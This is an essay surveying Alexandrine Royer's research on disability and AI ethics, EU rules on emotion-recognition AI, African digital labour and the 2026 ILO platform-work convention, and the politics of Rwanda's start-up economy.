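Royer also worked on a project that began from what disabled people wanted from technology. JUST AI (Joining Up Society and Technology in AI) was a British research network on the ethics of data and AI, supported by the Arts and Humanities Research Council and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. In her profile, Royer names Louise Hickman and Alexa Hagerty, co-author of the 2019 review of global AI ethics, as the project's leaders. They appear to have led its disability strand, since the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Access as a responsible technology?* names Alison Powell of the London School of Economics as the network's head. Hickman co-convened its working group on rights, access and refusal, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Dr Louise Hickman*, and Hagerty chaired public discussions on the same themes.

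The group brought critical disability studies into AI ethics and commissioned research and artwork, as Powell explains on an LSE blog. Royer describes the project's subject as disability justice, a framework that gives priority to people who face several kinds of exclusion at once. According to lagphase in *Nothing About Us Without Us*, disabled activists developed the framework in 2005 because they felt that the disability rights movement focused on straight white men with physical disabilities.

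Royer worked with visually impaired scholars to develop ideas for more inclusive virtual reality, which usually relies on images shown in a headset. She gives no dates for the work and lists no publication from it, but other projects show two possible approaches. One is to keep the visual world and add help. In *Understanding the Use of a Large Language Model-Powered Guide*, Collins, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied an AI guide for blind and low-vision users of virtual reality, modelled on a sighted human guide. The other is to build the world differently from the start. *How the Blind Burners collective opened pathways for non-visual access*, by Balasubramanian and Hainsworth, recounts how a collective of blind, low-vision and sighted artists made its own virtual worlds in summer 2021 on the principle that "VR does not stand for visual reality".

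A guide is practical because it can be added to existing worlds, but its user depends on what it describes. At a JUST AI event that Hagerty chaired, the computing researcher Alex Taylor was to question the habit of treating access as a problem awaiting a technical solution, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Prototyping AI ethics futures*. The emotion trainers in Royer's abstract reflect the same habit, since they treat an autistic person's expression as the thing to fix.

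### The European ban

In her Brookings article, Royer complained that no policy settled who had rights over "emotion" data. The European Union has since banned some uses of emotion-reading AI. Article 5(1)(f) of its AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, prohibits selling, putting into service or using AI systems to "infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for systems intended for medical or safety reasons. A recital, or explanatory passage before the articles, narrows this exception to systems sold "strictly" for those reasons, such as therapeutic use, as the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *AI Act Documents* show.

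The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and the rules for enforcing it since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to *EU AI Act prohibited practices*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Article 5 in July 2026, but the new bans concern sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material.

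Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives two examples of what the emotion rule forbids in *Prohibited practices*. A call centre may not use webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger, and nobody may use AI to monitor the attention of students or teachers. The rule does not cover a stress band bought for home use, so much of the wellness market in Royer's article falls outside it. Her two training cases could also have different legal outcomes. A school would probably break the law by using emotion recognition in ordinary social skills lessons, while a developer of autism therapy could try to rely on the medical exception.

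The reasons for the ban closely follow the scientific objection. *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (Global Workplace Law & Policy, 2025) quotes Recital 44 on the technology's "limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability". These are the three shortcomings from the 2019 review, and Royer lists them in almost the same words in her Brookings article.

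A ban based on the tools' unreliability becomes harder to defend if they improve. The philosopher Alexandra Prégent therefore asks what would be wrong with a system that worked, according to Leiden University's *What would happen to human interaction if AI could read our emotions?* (2026). In one of her scenarios, a hospital's system flags a surgeon as emotionally unstable before an operation. The surgeon is going through a divorce and believes she can operate safely, but she has to explain her private life to her employer. Under the present Act, the hospital could try to defend the system on safety grounds.

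## Digital labour and start-ups in Africa, 2021–2026

Royer wrote *The urgent need for regulating global ghost work*, an article for Brookings. It covers workers who do many kinds of online tasks, including labelling the faces and voices used to train emotion-reading software. The article had appeared by 26 October 2021, when the hosts of the podcast Utilizing Tech interviewed her on the subject in *The Invisible Workers Behind the AI Algorithms with Alexandrine Royer* (2021) and linked to the article. They introduced her as a student fellow at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, an AI research centre at Cambridge.

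The term "ghost work" comes from Mary L. Gray, a researcher at Microsoft, and Siddharth Suri, according to Harvard Law School's *The hidden labor supporting algorithms*. Royer warns of a "new digital global underclass", nearly repeating the words "a New Global Underclass" in the subtitle of Gray and Suri's book.

### Microwork and macrowork

Royer divides online labour into microwork and macrowork. Microwork consists of simple, repetitive tasks that need little training, such as categorising products, checking data or removing violent images. Workers find it on platforms like Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Macrowork consists of longer, more specialised projects, such as software development or translation, which freelancers find on platforms like Upwork. For example, a company building a shopping app might pay people a few cents for each picture they label "shoe" or "bag", and hire a freelance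 programmer for three months to write the app.

Governments, development banks and technology companies had promised that such work would bring prosperity to Africa. Royer lists some of the investments behind the promise, including a technology city outside Nairobi that would cost the Kenyan government an estimated $14.5 billion. Google and the International Finance Corporation forecast that the continent's internet economy would be worth $180 billion by 2025. Yet only about half of South Africans were online. Jumia, an online retailer that many people saw as an African Amazon, was briefly worth $3 billion, but its shares fell sharply within weeks of their debut in New York. Royer argues that talk of digital riches hides the insecure work that most of the continent's digital workers do for clients in North America and Europe.

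Royer attributes much of the insecurity to the workers' legal status. By classing them as self-employed, platforms and their clients avoid responsibility for social security and labour protections, although they still control the work closely, with screenshots of workers' screens every ten minutes. Workers in South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria said clients assumed they were uneducated, and African freelancers often hid their location to get better offers. Royer calls ghost workers "the new extractive commodity", extending to labour the comparison her 2020 guide made between data and colonial raw materials.

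She also explains why this work matters to readers outside Africa. Workers review posts that users have flagged as hate speech or conspiracy theories, and they often have to use their own judgement to decide whether a post stays up. If the company trains a model on these decisions, they also affect how the model treats similar posts. Royer therefore urges American officials to look closely at the work ghost workers do, especially given public concern about disinformation. How much one person's judgement matters depends on the company's procedure. If three people label each post and the company follows the majority, one careless label usually doesn't change the result, but an insult that none of the three recognises will enter the training data as harmless.

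Royer cites the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, to show how much of this work goes on with little or no government monitoring. The agency estimated that clients posted about 10,000 new tasks an hour on Mechanical Turk and workers completed 7,500, which would be 180,000 completed tasks a day. The figures don't show how many of the workers were African, and Royer acknowledges that people in the United States, Canada and Britain also do a significant amount of platform work. The figures also don't support her separate claim that a growing pool of workers was pushing wages down, because clients were posting a third more tasks than workers completed. Many of the tasks perhaps paid too little to be worth doing.

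Much of her evidence on working conditions closely follows Anwar and Graham's study of 65 freelancers, which she had summarised for MAIEI. This is another weakness, because those freelancers used Upwork, which she classifies as a macrowork platform, while her argument about algorithms mostly concerns microwork. Later research on data labelling and content moderation partly fills the gap. In *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa in an Era of Digital Apartheid*, Pidoux (2025) found this work in 43 of the continent's 55 countries, where 17 major firms served mostly North American and European clients. The workers had short-term contracts and suffered psychological stress.

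Pidoux's findings support Royer's account of workers' insecurity but not her explanation of it. Workers at an outsourcing company already have an employer. Their insecurity comes from short contracts, which a rule against false self-employment would not lengthen.

### Income and a step towards formal work

The first argument for the platforms is based on what their workers would otherwise be doing. Royer acknowledged in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, her November 2020 summary of the Upwork study, that gig work in Africa could lead to regular employment. She left this out of the Brookings article, where she conceded only that platforms gave African workers new sources of income before she discussed falling wages.

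Digital platforms could help people move into formal work by documenting their income. A woman who types documents for her neighbours for cash has no proof of what she earns. If she worked through a platform that recorded every payment, she could use those records to register as self-employed, pay tax and join a social security scheme, if her country has one that accepts her. To test this idea fairly, researchers could follow new freelancers and similar people who never joined a platform for several years, and count how many in each group reached a stable job.

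How strictly governments should regulate freelancing depends partly on how many freelancers move on to better work. Stricter rules put little at risk if few do, but if many do, rules that make beginners more expensive to hire could keep some of them from getting a first contract.

### The 2026 convention on platform work

Royer had cited a January 2019 call by an ILO-appointed commission for an international system to govern labour platforms. Jeffrey Vogt, a labour lawyer at the Solidarity Center, recounts on the OnLabor blog that a meeting of experts in 2022 ended without conclusions after a late-night walkout, and that the first negotiations, in 2025, settled little beyond definitions and scope. On 12 June 2026, seven years after the commission's call, the ILO's annual conference adopted Convention No. 193, the first binding global standard for platform work. The vote was 406 to 8, with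 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026).

In the preamble to the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), the negotiators drew on both sides of the argument, crediting platforms with "new pathways for the formalization of work" and recognising shortcomings in working conditions. The articles address most of Royer's complaints, though often only in part.

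| Royer's complaint | What states must ensure | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms class workers as self-employed | The facts of the work, more than the contract, decide a worker's status | Genuinely self-employed workers keep that status |
| Pay is very low | Employees earn at least any applicable minimum wage | States need only consider extending this to the self-employed |
| Workers pay for their own internet | Employees get compensation for expenses, as national law provides | The self-employed have no such guarantee |
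| Clients withhold wages | Workers receive what is due on time, and can ask for a review if an automated decision stops a payment | The right to a review does not extend to a client's own refusal to pay |
| Software watches workers' screens | Platforms tell workers in advance about automated monitoring | The monitoring can continue, within privacy safeguards |

Vogt considers the limit on the pay guarantee the major compromise. He also argues that the duty to classify workers correctly strongly supports a presumption of employment, under which a platform would have to prove that someone was not its employee. That could help microworkers more than macroworkers, because a labeller whose platform sets the rate and assigns the tasks looks much more like an employee than a translator who has several clients and sets her own rates.

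The convention omits some of Royer's concerns. She had cited ILO criteria including that platforms should tell workers who their customers are and mark tasks that could cause psychological harm. The convention includes only a general duty to prevent work-related illness. It also gives internet users no right to know how moderators reach their decisions. Human Rights Watch says the convention covers data labelling and content moderation, but the convention's definitions require a digital labour platform to organise or facilitate the work. An AI company that simply hires an outsourcing firm might fall outside them.

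The convention binds only states that ratify it. It comes into force twelve months after the second ratification, so it cannot take effect before mid-2027. In September 2026 trade unionists in Mauritius were still pressing their labour minister to ratify, according to *Mauritius*, a report by BWI, an international federation of building workers' unions. The conference also ran out of time to finish a companion recommendation with more detailed guidance.

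In the index Royer cited, American employers used the most online labour, followed by British ones. The United States voted against the convention and Britain abstained. Neither vote stops an African government from acting, because each state applies the rules to people who work in its own territory. Kenya, for example, could protect a labeller in Nairobi whose client was in California. The greater difficulty is that the client could send the work elsewhere. Royer had named Bangladeshis, whose government also abstained, among the low bidders competing with African freelancers.

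### From digital labourers to founders

Royer's doctorate began close to the subject of the Brookings article. An early University of Cambridge profile describes a planned project on digital entrepreneurship and labour in Rwanda, focused on how internet technologies connected to the ambitions of people "becoming digital labourers". Her current Cambridge profile summarises the finished thesis as largely about start-up founders instead, and she does not explain the change there. The new focus alters the problem considerably, because founders depend on investors who believe in a product that may take years, rather than on clients who will pay for a task this week.

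The thesis examines how technology entrepreneurship became a development strategy for Rwanda's government and its international donors. Royer spent much of her fieldwork around accelerators, programmes that train founders for a few weeks or months and introduce them to investors. The state or foreign donors paid for the ones she discusses, which tried to instil a "start-up mindset" in young, middle-class residents of Kigali. She argues that these young people used the programmes for their own social advancement. A graduate whose company failed, for example, might still get a job offer from a development agency worker she met through the programme. Royer contrasts these young people with global technology elites, who used political connections to extract value from the country's new "digital frontier".

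On 10 December 2024, while Royer was still a doctoral candidate, the anthropology site FocaalBlog published *‘In Kigali, life is expensive’*, an article based on her fieldwork. Officially, the price of common foods had risen by 35%, but residents thought the increase was much higher. Foreign delegates at conferences praised President Paul Kagame for turning Rwanda into a technology leader. Meanwhile, founders were dismissing staff and giving up their desks in shared offices, and they worried about how this would affect their reputations.

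One founder, whom Royer calls Shema, sold educational technology. He told her potatoes had reached 1,500 Rwandan francs a kilo, while the average teacher earned 70,000 francs, enough for about 47 kilos. School directors were trying to keep their teachers and had little money left for his product. Shema had worked his way up from kitchen staff to hotel management, and he complained that the rich young people who made policy had never shopped at an ordinary market. When Royer asked what needed to change, he said the elites were in charge and the system should serve "the masses".

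Royer argues that complaints about prices let people voice political frustrations safely in a country where open criticism could bring accusations of disloyalty or worse. Her conversation with Shema supports this well, because he went from talking about potatoes to talking about the president's office without much prompting. A cleaner called Hope similarly went from praising Kagame for saving lives to saying that she could not live on three days' work a week and that the law forbade poor women to sell food in the street, which they could do in Uganda. Some people, though, may have been complaining only about prices. Royer's long acquaintance with them is the main protection against reading too much into such remarks.

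### The politics of projection

The thesis rests on what Royer calls the politics of projection, in which start-ups and the Rwandan state both win support by performing a future that nobody has yet built. She defines projection as both a performance directed at the future and a way of representing the country, which leaves some things out.

Suppose a founder in Kigali wants to sell a learning app to schools. She has a few slides and a mock-up of the screen, but no working software. Investors are paying for what the app might become, so she presents it as though thousands of pupils will soon be using it. If they believe her, their money pays for programmers, and the app may come to exist because she acted as if it would. Meanwhile, officials are showing a donor around a new technology district. The donor sees modern buildings and young people at laptops, and takes them as evidence of a prosperous,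 reconciled country that deserves more support. The two performances help each other, because an impressive building makes the founder look more credible and the presence of founders makes the district more convincing.

Everyone at a pitch knows that the product is unfinished, so the performance is different from lying. Royer criticises what it hides. She argues that the state's version attracts donors and investors while masking "deepening economic inequalities", and that the ruling party uses its vision of the future to deny present insecurity and memories of violence. In 2020 she had warned that the outside world might forget the victims of the genocide, and in the thesis that danger comes from the Rwandan state as well.

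Governments and companies everywhere advertise futures they have not built, so the concept alone does not explain what is particular to Rwanda. The risk of punishment for criticism may help explain it. According to the inflation article, lists of forbidden behaviour hung on school walls, and talking negatively about the country could bring punishment. A citizen who voices doubts about the technology district therefore risks much more than an investor who criticises the learning app and keeps her money, which makes the state's picture of the future harder to correct.

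Royer would need household income data from several years to establish that the gap between rich and poor was widening across Rwanda. People told her that the rich were getting richer, and founders and cleaners can describe what that is like, but their accounts can't establish a national trend. Her profile summary mentions no income data, and it lists no publications from the thesis that might include any.

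### The case for Rwanda's results

Supporters of Rwanda's strategy dispute that it is mostly for show. The World Bank blog post *From ambition to action* describes founders in Kigali who had struggled to find capital three months earlier and were now closing deals and hiring. One of the featured start-ups, Kayko, makes tools that let small businesses process payments and track stock, so at least some founders had working products, not just mock-ups. The Rwandan government set up the programme that supported them, and the World Bank and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank backed it with $200 million.

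The Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank in London, reports in *The Rwanda Britain Ignored* that Rwanda's economy grew by more than 7% a year on average during the years of Britain's abandoned plan to send asylum seekers there. It also reports that a company could register in six hours and that registered investment commitments reached $3.2 billion in 2024, up 32% on the year before.

The growth rate is the strongest evidence among these figures because it measures past output. Investment commitments are promises, so they are also a form of projection. None of the figures contradicts Royer on inequality, since an economy can grow quickly while its poorest people fall behind.

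The founders the World Bank described as hiring and those Royer described as struggling may or may not have been typical of their time. The World Bank was helping to pay for the programme and had a reason to choose successes, while Royer was writing about a period of rising prices. Counting how many of the companies the programme accepted and rejected survived would be more informative than either set of stories, but the existing data may not be good enough for that. In an interview with TechCabal (2026), a representative of Innovate Rwanda, a platform for the country's start-up sector, said that some companies in its data were not really start-ups and were included because they had raised money and named Rwanda as one of the places where they operated.

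*Building a Services Hub?*, a scholarly article on Rwanda's economic strategy, takes a view between the two. It argues that Rwanda's relations with its neighbours have repeatedly contradicted Kagame's image as a champion of African unity, but finds that the image "reaped some dividends". The African Union's support helped Rwanda become the headquarters of the African Medicines Agency and persuade the German drug company BioNTech to manufacture in Kigali. This fits Royer's account of how projection attracts support, and shows that even a partly false image can bring in lasting institutions. Her concept also raises the question of who gets the jobs in them, which the list of successes doesn't answer.

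### Venture capital and the "post-Aid" claim

Royer is now a postdoctoral affiliate at Cambridge, and her research has moved from founders seeking money to the people who invest it. She is studying venture capital funds that invest across Africa and whose managers were born there or are of African descent. Venture capital funds collect money from investors and buy shares in young companies, expecting a few large successes to cover the losses from many failures.

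Venture fund managers have a practical reason to think of Africa as one market. Rwanda has about 14 million people, too few for most start-ups to grow as large as a venture fund needs. A payments company that could operate in 20 countries would be far more attractive, but it would face 20 sets of rules and many currencies. Royer wants to know how the managers imagine an integrated Africa and try to bring it about, and whether Pan-Africanism, historically a movement for the political unity and freedom of African peoples, is changing as investors adopt it.

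In the project, Royer also questions a claim by African governments, development agencies and international financial institutions that the continent is entering a "post-Aid" era, in which a surge of foreign direct investment drives its development. She asks what changes this promises, for whom and where. Her profile gives no findings, so it is too early to say whether she will reject the claim. Studying venture capital can test only part of it, because foreign direct investment also pays for mines, factories and telephone networks.

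Her earlier work gives a reason to check whether the new venture funds also raise much of their money from development agencies, since some of what governments call investment would then still depend on aid budgets. In the Brookings article, she listed a $76 million pledge from France's development agency to an African start-up fund, and a World Bank accelerator that helped start-ups attract capital.
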